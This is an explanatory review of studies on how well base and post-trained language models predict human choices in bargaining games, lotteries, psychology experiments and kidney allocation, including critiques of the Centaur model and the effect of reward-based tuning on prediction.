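In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value with each round of delay. If they never agree, both get nothing. In the persuasion game, a seller who usually knows whether a product is good sends the buyer a message about it. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer must decide over 20 rounds whether to believe the messages. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else for no gain. The fourth type consists of two classic games, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays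 than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

A language model played the other side in every game. Participants in the first three games did not know this, and those in the fourth knew only that it was possible.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and what people did. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

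| Game | Decision to predict | Number of decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or reject a split | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Buy or don't buy | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept the price or refuse it | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | One of two moves | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The base models predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons, and the tuned models did in 22. Some differences were large. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.39 with people's decisions, while those from the tuned version correlated at −0.27, so the tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The median gap in bargaining also grew with model size, from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

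These counts leave out more than half of the 480 possible comparisons. The researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model often gave its probability to words that weren't valid answers, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. With every comparison included, the base models still won 380 to 100, though this is less than half the headline ratio. The reported probability of the main result arising by chance is below one in 10⁴⁰. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, although 32 of the 120 pairs are versions of Qwen and some base models share a tuned partner. Even so, the base models won more often in all seven of the largest model families.

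Shapira and colleagues tested whether the prompts had favoured the base models. When both models in a pair read plain text, the base models won five times as often as the tuned ones. When both read the tuned model's chat template, which the base model had never been trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. The researchers also varied the instructions for bargaining and negotiation, telling models to predict a participant's decision, to watch as an outside observer, or to answer as someone selfish, emotional or committed to fairness. Across ten versions of the prompt, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Four other versions were unusable, mainly because base models stopped giving recognisable answers when the prompt did not end in a data record for them to complete.

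### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

The advantage of the base models depended on the history of the game.

| Game | First round: base wins to tuned wins | Later rounds: base wins to tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The tuned models led in all three first rounds, but only their lead in bargaining is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows a similar change, with tuned models winning 20 to 12 in the first three rounds and base models winning 93 to 23 in the next four.

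Shapira and colleagues think people behave more as theory predicts when they have no history with an opponent. After a few rounds, they start to retaliate, reward cooperation and act on the other player's reputation. Raters might not approve of a vengeful answer, so tuning would make a model expect less revenge than people take.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve approval, is that tuning may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns. A base model is trained only to continue text, and a record of someone's moves is a pattern to continue. Tuning may teach the model to treat each prompt as a new request. Both explanations predict that base models will do better as the history grows. Researchers could distinguish them by testing models on players whose habits raters would applaud, such as someone who always forgives. Tuned models should predict these players well if tuning makes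 them expect approved behaviour, but should still do worse than base models if it weakens their use of history.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,416 one-shot games, in which each player chooses once between two moves. Tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the solution in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. This fits the idea that tuning moves predictions towards game-theoretic solutions, which helps where people's choices roughly match them.

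However, in the detailed results for these games, every model's correlation with people's choices is close to zero, and none is above 0.16. The study excludes pairs in which both correlations are below 0.3, so it should have excluded every pair. Either the count and the detailed results come from different calculations, or one of them is wrong. Until that is resolved, the one-shot result deserves less confidence than the others.

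On the lotteries, the tuned models led 62 to 28 overall, but the results differed between model families. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model had the higher correlation in 21, and three were tied to two decimal places. The tuned model did better in all eight Llama pairs. After tuning, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for Qwen2 72B. Tuning seems to have helped most when the base model could make little sense of the problem, and sometimes to have hurt when the base model already predicted people well. If so, the tuned models' lead comes more from understanding the question than from capturing people's attitudes to risk.

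### How rewards change a model's probabilities

Shapira and colleagues explain the narrowing of a model's predictions with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually don't let a model chase reward without limit, because it might drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer *x*, π(*x*) is the new probability and *r*(*x*) is the reward, training tries to maximise

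$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

A larger β means a heavier penalty, so here β limits change, unlike the β in the softmax choice rule, which makes choices sharper. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires $r(x)-\beta\ln[\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)]$ to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

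Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.4. Accepting earns a reward of 1, rejecting earns 0, and β is 0.5. The probability of accepting is multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4, which gives 4.43, while "reject" stays at 0.4. After rescaling so the two sum to 1, "accept" has a probability of about 0.92. With β at 2, it would rise only to 0.71.

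If 60% of people accept, the base model's average negative log-likelihood is 0.67 and the tuned model's is 1.05. The tuned model would do worse than a 50/50 prediction (0.69), even though both models correctly predict that most people accept.

This explains overconfidence but not the results in repeated games. If accepting earned the same extra reward in every situation, training would raise the probability of acceptance everywhere without changing how the situations rank by that probability. That could hardly turn a correlation of 0.39 into −0.27. Such a reversal requires rewards that differ between situations in a way that conflicts with what people do.

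Suppose people accept 70% of fair offers but only 30% of offers from someone who has just insulted them, and the base model predicts both rates correctly. Raters don't mind how a player answers a fair offer, but they like a player who makes peace after an insult, so accepting earns an extra reward of 1 only after an insult. With β at 0.5, the model's prediction stays at 70% for fair offers but rises from 30% to 76% after an insult, so it now wrongly predicts that people accept more often when they have been insulted.

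Neither study measured rewards in these games, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Raters mostly judged chat answers, so any effect on bargaining would have to carry over from those. The formula also gives the ideal result of one kind of training, while the tuned models in the 120 pairs were trained with various combinations of methods.

### Why the choice of score matters

Binz and colleagues found that post-training generally makes predictions worse, while Shapira and colleagues found that it helps with lotteries. Part of the difference may come from whether the model sees a participant's earlier choices. It usually sees many of them in Psych-201, which consists of whole sessions, but it saw none in the lotteries. Base models also did best in the games when they could see many earlier choices.

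The two studies also score predictions differently. Negative log-likelihood depends on the size of each predicted probability, while correlation measures only how closely predictions rise and fall with people's choices. A constructed example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that in three problems, 20%, 50% and 80% of people choose option A. One model predicts 2%, 50% and 98%, and another predicts 45%, 40% and 60%.

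| Score | Bold model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true shares (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Individual choices guessed correctly | 70% | 70% |
| SimBench score (higher is better) | 40 | 8 |

The bold model's predictions correlate perfectly with the true shares, because both rise in equal steps. But the model gives only a 2% chance to something that a fifth of people do, and negative log-likelihood penalizes that heavily, so it scores worse than always predicting 50%. The timid model scores slightly better than that 50% baseline, although it puts the three problems in the wrong order.

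The last row uses the SimBench score, which is based on the gap between predicted and true shares. The bold model is off by 12 percentage points on average, the timid one by 18 and an even guess by 20. An 18-point gap lowers the score by the same amount wherever it occurs, so the bold model does much better on this measure. Someone who compared only negative log-likelihoods would pick the timid model, even though the bold one has the better correlation and SimBench score.

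A tuned model could therefore score better on lotteries by correlation but worse by negative log-likelihood if it ranked the lotteries well but made its predictions too extreme. GPT-4o's predictions were too extreme in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it predicted that everyone would choose the same way.

Overconfidence is only part of the cause. On experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues counted how often a model's most probable option was the one the person chose. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, in all three families. Pushing probabilities towards 0% and 100% doesn't change which option is most probable, as the third row of the table shows. Some post-trained models must therefore also have ranked the wrong option first more often.

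To separate the two problems, researchers could use some participants' choices to fit a single number that scales down all of a model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to an option), then score the adjusted predictions on the other participants. Multiplying the bold model's log-odds by 0.36 turns its predictions into exactly 20%, 50% and 80%, and its negative log-likelihood falls to 0.56, the lowest possible. No such adjustment can correct the timid model, because its second and third predictions are both too low. If post-trained models caught up with base models after this adjustment, overconfidence would explain most of the gap. The accuracy results suggest they would catch up only partly.

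### Agreement, disagreement and stated percentages

On SimBench, whether tuning helps depends largely on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where almost everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation of −0.94), and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions.

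The benefit of tuning disappeared at a spread of about 0.8, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that all options are equally popular. For a question with two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. If Kahneman and Tversky's problems were typical, tuning would help slightly on the first, where people split 80 to 20, and hurt on the second, where they split 65 to 35.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning's direct effect, probably through better understanding of instructions, added 6.5 points to the score, while making the answers less varied took away 1.7. Tuning therefore improved the score overall, unlike in the Psych-201 comparison. But the improvement partly reflects a difference in method, because the tuned models wrote out percentages, which improves their scores, while the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly.

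A tuned model may therefore contain more information about the spread of people's answers than its probabilities reflect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this with tests in which models had to produce answers in set proportions. It also provides some of the most direct evidence that tuning causes the narrowing. The researchers calculated how tuning had changed the parameters of a Qwen2.5 base model, then applied that change to the base model in steps from 0% to 125%. The model's answers moved further from the target proportions with each step.

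Someone with only a tuned model could simulate a population by asking the model for percentages and then drawing the choices with a random number generator. This should restore some of the variety lost when the model plays each person itself, but it won't help if the percentages are wrong. Nobody seems to have tried it on the later rounds of the games, where the tuned models did worst. Shapira and colleagues used only the models' direct probabilities, including when they asked the models to predict what a participant would do.

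Tuning also affects how well a model's uncertainty matches people's. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared measures of models' uncertainty with people's uncertainty about the same questions. On nearly every measure, tuned models matched people less well than their base versions did, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The poorer match makes tuned models less useful for simulating people, because a person who is unsure is more likely to choose differently next time.

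### Models without a public base version

Both 2026 studies could compare only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies with closed models rarely release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure how post-training changed the most capable assistants. Shapira and colleagues' largest models had just over 70 billion parameters. The gap in their games widened with model size, which gives no reason to expect it to disappear in larger models. However, developers of closed models may train them differently.

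The results for closed models are mixed. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), general-purpose closed models were best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching the spread of answers in a group. The closed models may have done well because they are more capable in general, and their base versions might do even better.

An older study, *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024), could compare versions of GPT-3 because OpenAI had offered access to several of them. It tested the original model, an instruction-tuned version and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on subject–verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback was the most human-like, including in its errors, and it was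 less certain where people disagreed more.

This result is the opposite of what Binz and colleagues found. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Most speakers of a language agree about which verb form is right, and on SimBench, tuning helped where people agreed. GPT-3 was also much weaker than the models of 2026, so its base version may have misinterpreted some of the questions, as the Llama base models seem to have done with lotteries. Even so, the result shows that human feedback doesn't always make a model less like people.

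### Training on choices instead

Centaur is also a tuned model, but it was tuned on people's choices rather than on judgements of chat answers. It predicted people better than its base model did on the Psych-201 experiments that were not part of its training, though the gain was small by the usual convention (*d* = 0.28). Further training can therefore bring a model closer to people if it targets what people choose.

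Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, suggest that smaller models don't reliably share this gain. They trained 14 base models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. On new participants in the same experiments, all 14 beat the best untrained model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Only three beat it on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that they weren't trained on. The untrained Qwen3 scored 0.869 on those experiments, while the eight trained models that were easiest to compare scored between 0.788 and 1.033 (lower is better).

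This comparison is demanding because most of the trained models were smaller than the model they were compared with, so a model could improve on its own base version and still score worse than the larger one. Size mattered much more on the new experiments, where a tenfold increase improved the trained Qwen models' score by 0.104, compared with only 0.014 on the familiar ones. Choice data can teach even a small model people's habits in particular tasks, but applying those habits to a new task seems to require the broader knowledge of a large model.

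A developer may not need a language model to predict human choices in familiar tasks. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE from established ideas about memory and learning. It had roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur and was trained only on transcripts of experiments. After training on seven million choices from Psych-201, it predicted new participants better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies.

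CORE had an advantage because it learned from other participants in all of these experiments, while some of the experiments were missing from Centaur's training data. CORE was weakest at reproducing people's judgements about language and social situations, probably because it lacked the knowledge that people bring from outside the laboratory. A base language model learns much of that knowledge from ordinary text, but it is hard for developers to keep it usable for predicting people while they train the model to be a good assistant.

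## Does matching human choices mean deciding as people do?

A model like Centaur can predict that a cautious participant will stay cautious without using the odds, but it will be wrong when a gamble is so good that even a cautious participant would accept it. Centaur's critics suspect that it relies too heavily on such patterns. They have tested it by deleting information that a participant would need and by having it make the choices itself.

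### Deleting the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised psychological models even without the task description, and did worse on other tasks without the earlier choices. Centaur's developers had found something similar in two experiments, where it lost its advantage when given each problem on its own.

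Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks in which it had predicted people best. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and learn which kinds grow best in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding made three altered versions of the transcripts. The first left out the instructions but kept the account of each trial, the second kept only the keys the participant pressed, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

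Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. Given only the key presses, it beat them in two of the tasks. It always did best with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Ordering Centaur to output J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the transcripts show participants pressing other keys. After 20 such trials, a person guessing the next key would ignore the order too. Centaur's predictions for the first few choices would be more informative, when the transcript has hardly contradicted the order. Deleting the instructions also leaves much of the information about the task in place. In the garden task, the text still describes each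 tree and how many points it would have earned.

The result with key presses alone is harder to explain away, although Centaur, unlike the specialised models, again had the advantage of adjusting to each participant.

Centaur's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not answer its questions before publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but were enough to "shift the burden of proof". The developers' best evidence is probably the later finding by Binz and colleagues that Centaur's training improved its predictions in experiments it had not seen. That makes simple memorisation unlikely, but a general habit such as repeating oneself would also carry over to new experiments.

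### A test on 27 experiments

Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the deletion test on eight of the smaller models they had trained in the same way as Centaur. For each experiment, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *k* is the number of options and NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. With two options, guessing gives an NLL of 0.69. If a model's NLL is 0.44 with the full transcript and 0.48 with an altered one, *R* is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84.

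| What the models saw | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what participants saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Little more than the earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models needed the details of each trial but not most of the instructions. Earlier choices alone were enough in two of the tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

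Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent of the others. It did change the predictions in an experiment where people chose between sooner and later payments, as it should, because each offer depended on the previous answer.

This is good evidence against the claim that such models use only habits, though it doesn't test Centaur itself. A model that only lacked information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero, so they must have made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in their training. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from strange text rather than missing information.

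### Testing the test on simulated players

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, then tested whether such deletions reveal how the original choices were made. Xie simulated players who chose among four slot machines with drifting payouts. In one condition, the players picked the machine that looked best from their past payouts, apart from some random choices. Xie trained a Llama model on their choices using Centaur's method.

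With the payouts in the transcript, the model's average negative log-likelihood was 0.39. A copy trained without payouts scored 0.48, still far better than guessing (1.39). The choices themselves carry some information about the payouts, since a player who stays with one machine has probably been winning.

Xie then gave the first model each player's choices alongside another player's payouts. The rule that had produced the choices now predicted them far worse, and its score rose from 0.36 to 2.42. The model's score rose only from 0.39 to 0.59. Anyone who looked only at the model would conclude that payouts hardly mattered to these players, but the payouts determined every choice except the random ones.

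So a deletion test can show what a model depends on, but not what people depend on. The result also suggests that a good predictor may be unreliable outside the conditions it learned from, because it may react far too little when they change. A simple learning model predicted the choices less well than Llama (0.56), but its reaction to the swapped payouts was closer to that of the true rule. In a second task, where players searched a grid for rewards, Llama did better than the simple model on both measures. A model can therefore be accurate and also react realistically, but researchers have to check each separately.

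### Letting Centaur make the choices

Suppose a player picks one slot machine 55 times and then switches to another for 45 turns. A rule that predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. A program that uses this rule to make its own choices will never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain why they let Centaur play. In three tasks, they drew a choice from Centaur's probabilities at each step and added the choice and its result to the transcript.

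In the first task, one of two machines paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur had predicted the choices in this task better than the ordinary Llama model, but when it played, it adapted less to the swap than Llama did. In some runs it stayed with the machine that now paid out less often, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's switch looked more natural. The test used a simulated learner as the standard of comparison, so it doesn't measure how far Centaur was from real people.

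The second task did use human data. People have either one or six free choices between two machines, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played the task itself, it explored no more with six choices than with one. Centaur's developers had found that its average earnings in a task of this kind were close to people's, so a model can earn about as much as people do while playing differently.

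The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, kept using old rules after they stopped working and abandoned correct ones substantially more often than the comparison group of about 75 students. A specialised model predicted the students' choices better than Centaur did and played more like them.

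Namazova and colleagues conclude that Centaur is not yet a reliable stand-in for participants. How researchers turn a model's probabilities into actions may also affect such results, so *CogJev* (2026) records the two separately.

### Missing human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues looked for things Centaur can do that people can't. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article from *Science*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It could also give a reaction time of one millisecond when prompted. Bowers and colleagues' critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, attributes this to Centaur's lack of basic human constraints.

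A model with a good memory can still predict people, as long as it predicts that they will forget. If Centaur continues a participant's transcript with 256 correct digits, its prediction is wrong, so it fails to match the participant's output as well as their process.

Bowers's other objection is that a model could predict every choice correctly and still not explain how people decide, just as a digital clock can show the same time as a mechanical one without explaining how it works. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* applies this point to the task in which Centaur reproduced the human mixture of planning ahead and repeating rewarded choices, because Centaur has no explicit planning mechanism. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational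 Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads a story about a participant and predicts how it continues, so it never takes part in an experiment.

Oh and Gobet largely accept this. They don't regard their models as theories of the mind, and propose using them to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. If a psychological theory predicts much less of people's behavior than the model does, the theory is missing something. Centaur's developers used their model this way to improve a theory of how people choose between products.

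### Comparing the weights behind a day's schedule

Two sets of choices can look alike on average and still depend on different factors. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences between people and language models, using data on how 4,307 Americans spent a day. They sorted each person's 1,440 minutes into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They gave the models each person's age, education, earnings, sex, race and marital status, and asked the models to divide up that person's day.

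Their method assumes that people value each activity at a rate that falls as they do more of it. If $w_j$ is the weight that a person gives to activity *j* and $h_j$ is the time they spend on it, the person maximises

$$\sum_j w_j\ln h_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j h_j=1440$$

At the best division, an extra minute is worth the same in every activity. The value of an extra minute is $w_j/h_j$, so time must be proportional to weight:

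$$h_j=1440\times\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Someone with weights of 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 4 for sleep and 2 for everything else would work for 288 minutes and sleep for 576.

To run this calculation backwards, the researchers treat each weight as a sum of the person's characteristics, each multiplied by a coefficient, and search for the coefficients that bring the predicted days closest to the actual ones. They do this separately for the human days and for each model's days, then compare the coefficients.

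| Model | Average gap from the human coefficients |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.189 |

Excluding two groups with very few people, the largest gaps were for Black and married respondents. In the survey, Black respondents spent relatively more time on leisure than on other activities, with a coefficient of 0.164. The coefficients for DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o had the opposite sign, at −0.119, −0.100 and −0.053. A planner who used these models to predict demand for evening buses could predict the city's total correctly but still assign buses to the wrong districts.

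The direction of a difference in the coefficients is more reliable than its exact size. Qi and colleagues set every coefficient for "other activities" to zero as a baseline. Taken literally, their formula would then give those activities no time, although they filled 349 minutes of the average day.

XChoice also probably doesn't reveal how anyone decides. Someone who works nine hours because their employer requires it gets a high weight for work, as does someone who loves the job. A model that copied the survey's averages for each group would have nearly the same coefficients as people, without weighing anything. XChoice is better understood as a more detailed test of outputs, which can find errors that an overall average would hide.

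### A game with infinite expected value

Changing a problem and watching how the answer moves is more revealing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, did this with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The expected value is

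$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

which is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums to play.

Like people, most language models put a finite price on the St. Petersburg game, even though its expected value is infinite. With some randomness in their answers, 26 of 28 models named a finite price, and the median was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gave it an expected value of $21. A cautious person should offer no more for this version, because it can never pay more than the original, but 26 of the 28 models offered about its expected value. These figures imply that at least 11 models offered roughly twice as much, or more, for the limited game as for the original.

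Other changes also had odd effects. When the game was repeated 100 times with a cap of $100, about half of the models bid the full $100. Giving the player $100 or $10,000, or a poorly or highly paid job, often changed the bids little or inconsistently. Asking models to answer as a human, or using instruction-tuned versions instead of base models, often lowered the bids and removed some extreme ones, but most of these patterns remained.

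A likely explanation is that the models calculate when the calculation gives a usable number and otherwise repeat the kind of answer people give. The St. Petersburg game is a famous puzzle, so their training text probably contains many statements that people would pay only a few dollars to play. This explanation would also fit the finding that newer models follow expected value closely in simple gambles, but framing easily changes their answers when calculation can't settle the choice.

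Huang and colleagues defined in advance which responses counted as human-like, such as a bid below $21 in the shortened game. A person who did the calculation and bid exactly $21 would fail that test. But raising a bid for a worse game is a mistake by almost any standard, and a client couldn't rely on the caution of an adviser that did so.

### Human-like choices from arithmetic

Human-like patterns can also come from a model trained only on arithmetic. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million calculations. Some were like working out the expected value of a gamble (0.5 × 100 = 50), and others were like working out the present value of a delayed payment. If money loses 15% of its value for each year of waiting, $100 in two years is worth 0.85²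 × 100, or about $72, today.

The researchers fitted a regression to predict the share of people who chose each option, without the model itself ever making a choice. The regression's inputs were the model's internal activations for the value of each option and for the difference between them.

How well this worked depended on which numbers were common in training. In one version, every probability from 0 to 1 and every amount from 0 to 300 was equally likely. The other version used the same ranges but imitated real-life frequencies. Probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, as in the phrases English speakers use for chance, and small amounts were much more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts. This second version predicted people's choices best. It beat prospect theory on gambles and the standard psychological formula on delayed payments, and it also beat activations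 from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people depart from expected value mainly because they compute it imprecisely, having had more practice with some numbers than with others. If so, someone who takes a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 is probably misjudging the odds rather than valuing certainty.

The match with human choices is only weak support for the idea that the model decides as people do, because the final step was a regression fitted to human choices. That regression could draw on 960 numbers for each problem, whereas prospect theory has a handful of parameters. The model's activations must contain something useful, but the regression may have supplied much of the human pattern. The comparison between the two training sets is more convincing, because both versions used the same flexible regression and differed only in how often each number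 appeared in training. It suggests that some of what makes a model useful for predicting people can come from the statistics of its environment, without copying anyone's decisions.

### Rewarding a model for its explanations

Zhu and other colleagues later tried to get predictions and explanations from the same model. As Oh and Gobet describe, they applied reinforcement learning to people's choices between gambles, using a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Here, the reward depended on predicting what people chose. The reasoning causally affected how accurate the predictions were.

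But even if the reasoning causally affects the model's prediction, it may not be how the person decided. Two answers that predict the same choice earn the same reward, even if one explains the choice by misjudged odds and the other by a preference for certainty, so training doesn't favor the true explanation. Researchers could treat the explanations as hypotheses and test them on new problems where they imply different choices.

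Oh and Gobet think reinforcement learning is unlikely to reveal new mental mechanisms, because it mainly shifts probability among behaviours the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, the human-like patterns come largely from what people have written about how people choose, whereas the arithmetic model had no such text to learn from.

### The actress and the drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that learning to predict people does not make a system like them inside. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would work against drunkenness, because a drunk actress might mix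 up the people she was predicting.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that the best way to predict anger might be to become angry. People do something like this when they put themselves in someone else's place. It works because all human brains share a basic structure, so one can serve as a model of another. A language model begins with nothing like a human mind, so it has no such shortcut. They add that reasoning well about an uncertain event usually means considering several possibilities instead of acting one of them out.

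The analogy is persuasive partly because it uses drunkenness, which makes predictions worse. Caution about money and a liking for fairness don't, so training for accuracy wouldn't push a model to lose those traits, though it wouldn't necessarily create them either.

A stronger reply is that predicting a process in many new situations can require carrying out some of its steps. Nobody can predict a calculator's answers to unfamiliar sums without doing arithmetic. Similarly, a model that has to predict when people will give up on a slot machine may need to keep a running estimate of its payouts, as people seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something like this could happen when they grant that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk.

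On this view, a predictor may share particular steps with people without having their motives. Experiments have to determine which steps it shares. Centaur didn't switch machines when it played on its own, which suggests that it either had no good estimate of the payouts or didn't use one when it acted.

### Which uses need the same process

A company that wants to forecast its customers' next choice under familiar conditions needs only a model with accurate outputs. The same is true of a psychologist who wants to know how much behaviour a theory has yet to explain, provided the model uses the same information as the participants did.

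Simulated participants have to meet a higher standard, because their choices must stay realistic when they act on their own earlier choices and when an experimenter changes the task. Meeting this standard still doesn't require a human-like process. Namazova and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. An assistant that decides when to send its user a reminder also needs a predictor that stays accurate when circumstances change, because the reminder changes the user's situation.

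Psychologists who want to explain a choice need a model whose steps correspond to the person's, and so does anyone who wants to rely on a model's human-like caution in untested situations. Either of Bowers's two clocks is good enough for catching a train, but the owner has to know which kind it is to predict what will happen when the battery runs out.

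## Tests in medical allocation and diagnosis

One of the best reasons for an assistant to follow people's choices is that people are entitled to run their own lives. That reason covers someone who takes a sure 3,000 over a gamble, but it doesn't apply when the choice is about someone else's life, as when a doctor misses a heart defect and the patient suffers the consequences. There is also no agreed standard to use instead. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that scholars have reached no global consensus on how to weigh values in triage, where medical staff decide which patients to treat first.

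### Choosing between two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared language models with participants in three earlier experiments. The participants read about two patients who needed the same kidney. The patient who didn't receive it would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year.

One experiment used 14 pairs of patient profiles. Each profile listed the patient's age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and number of dependent children (0 to 2). Nine pairs differed in only one of these attributes, and the other five required a trade-off between attributes. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 responded to all 14 pairs 60 times.

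Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependent children, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the one with fewer. That preference was unstable. Claude's choice changed in five of the 14 pairs when the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, and also in five when they swapped the order of the two patients.

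Answers also varied much more between people than within a single model. About 17% of human answers went against the majority for that pair, while a model's answers differed from its own most common answer 0.2% to 6% of the time.

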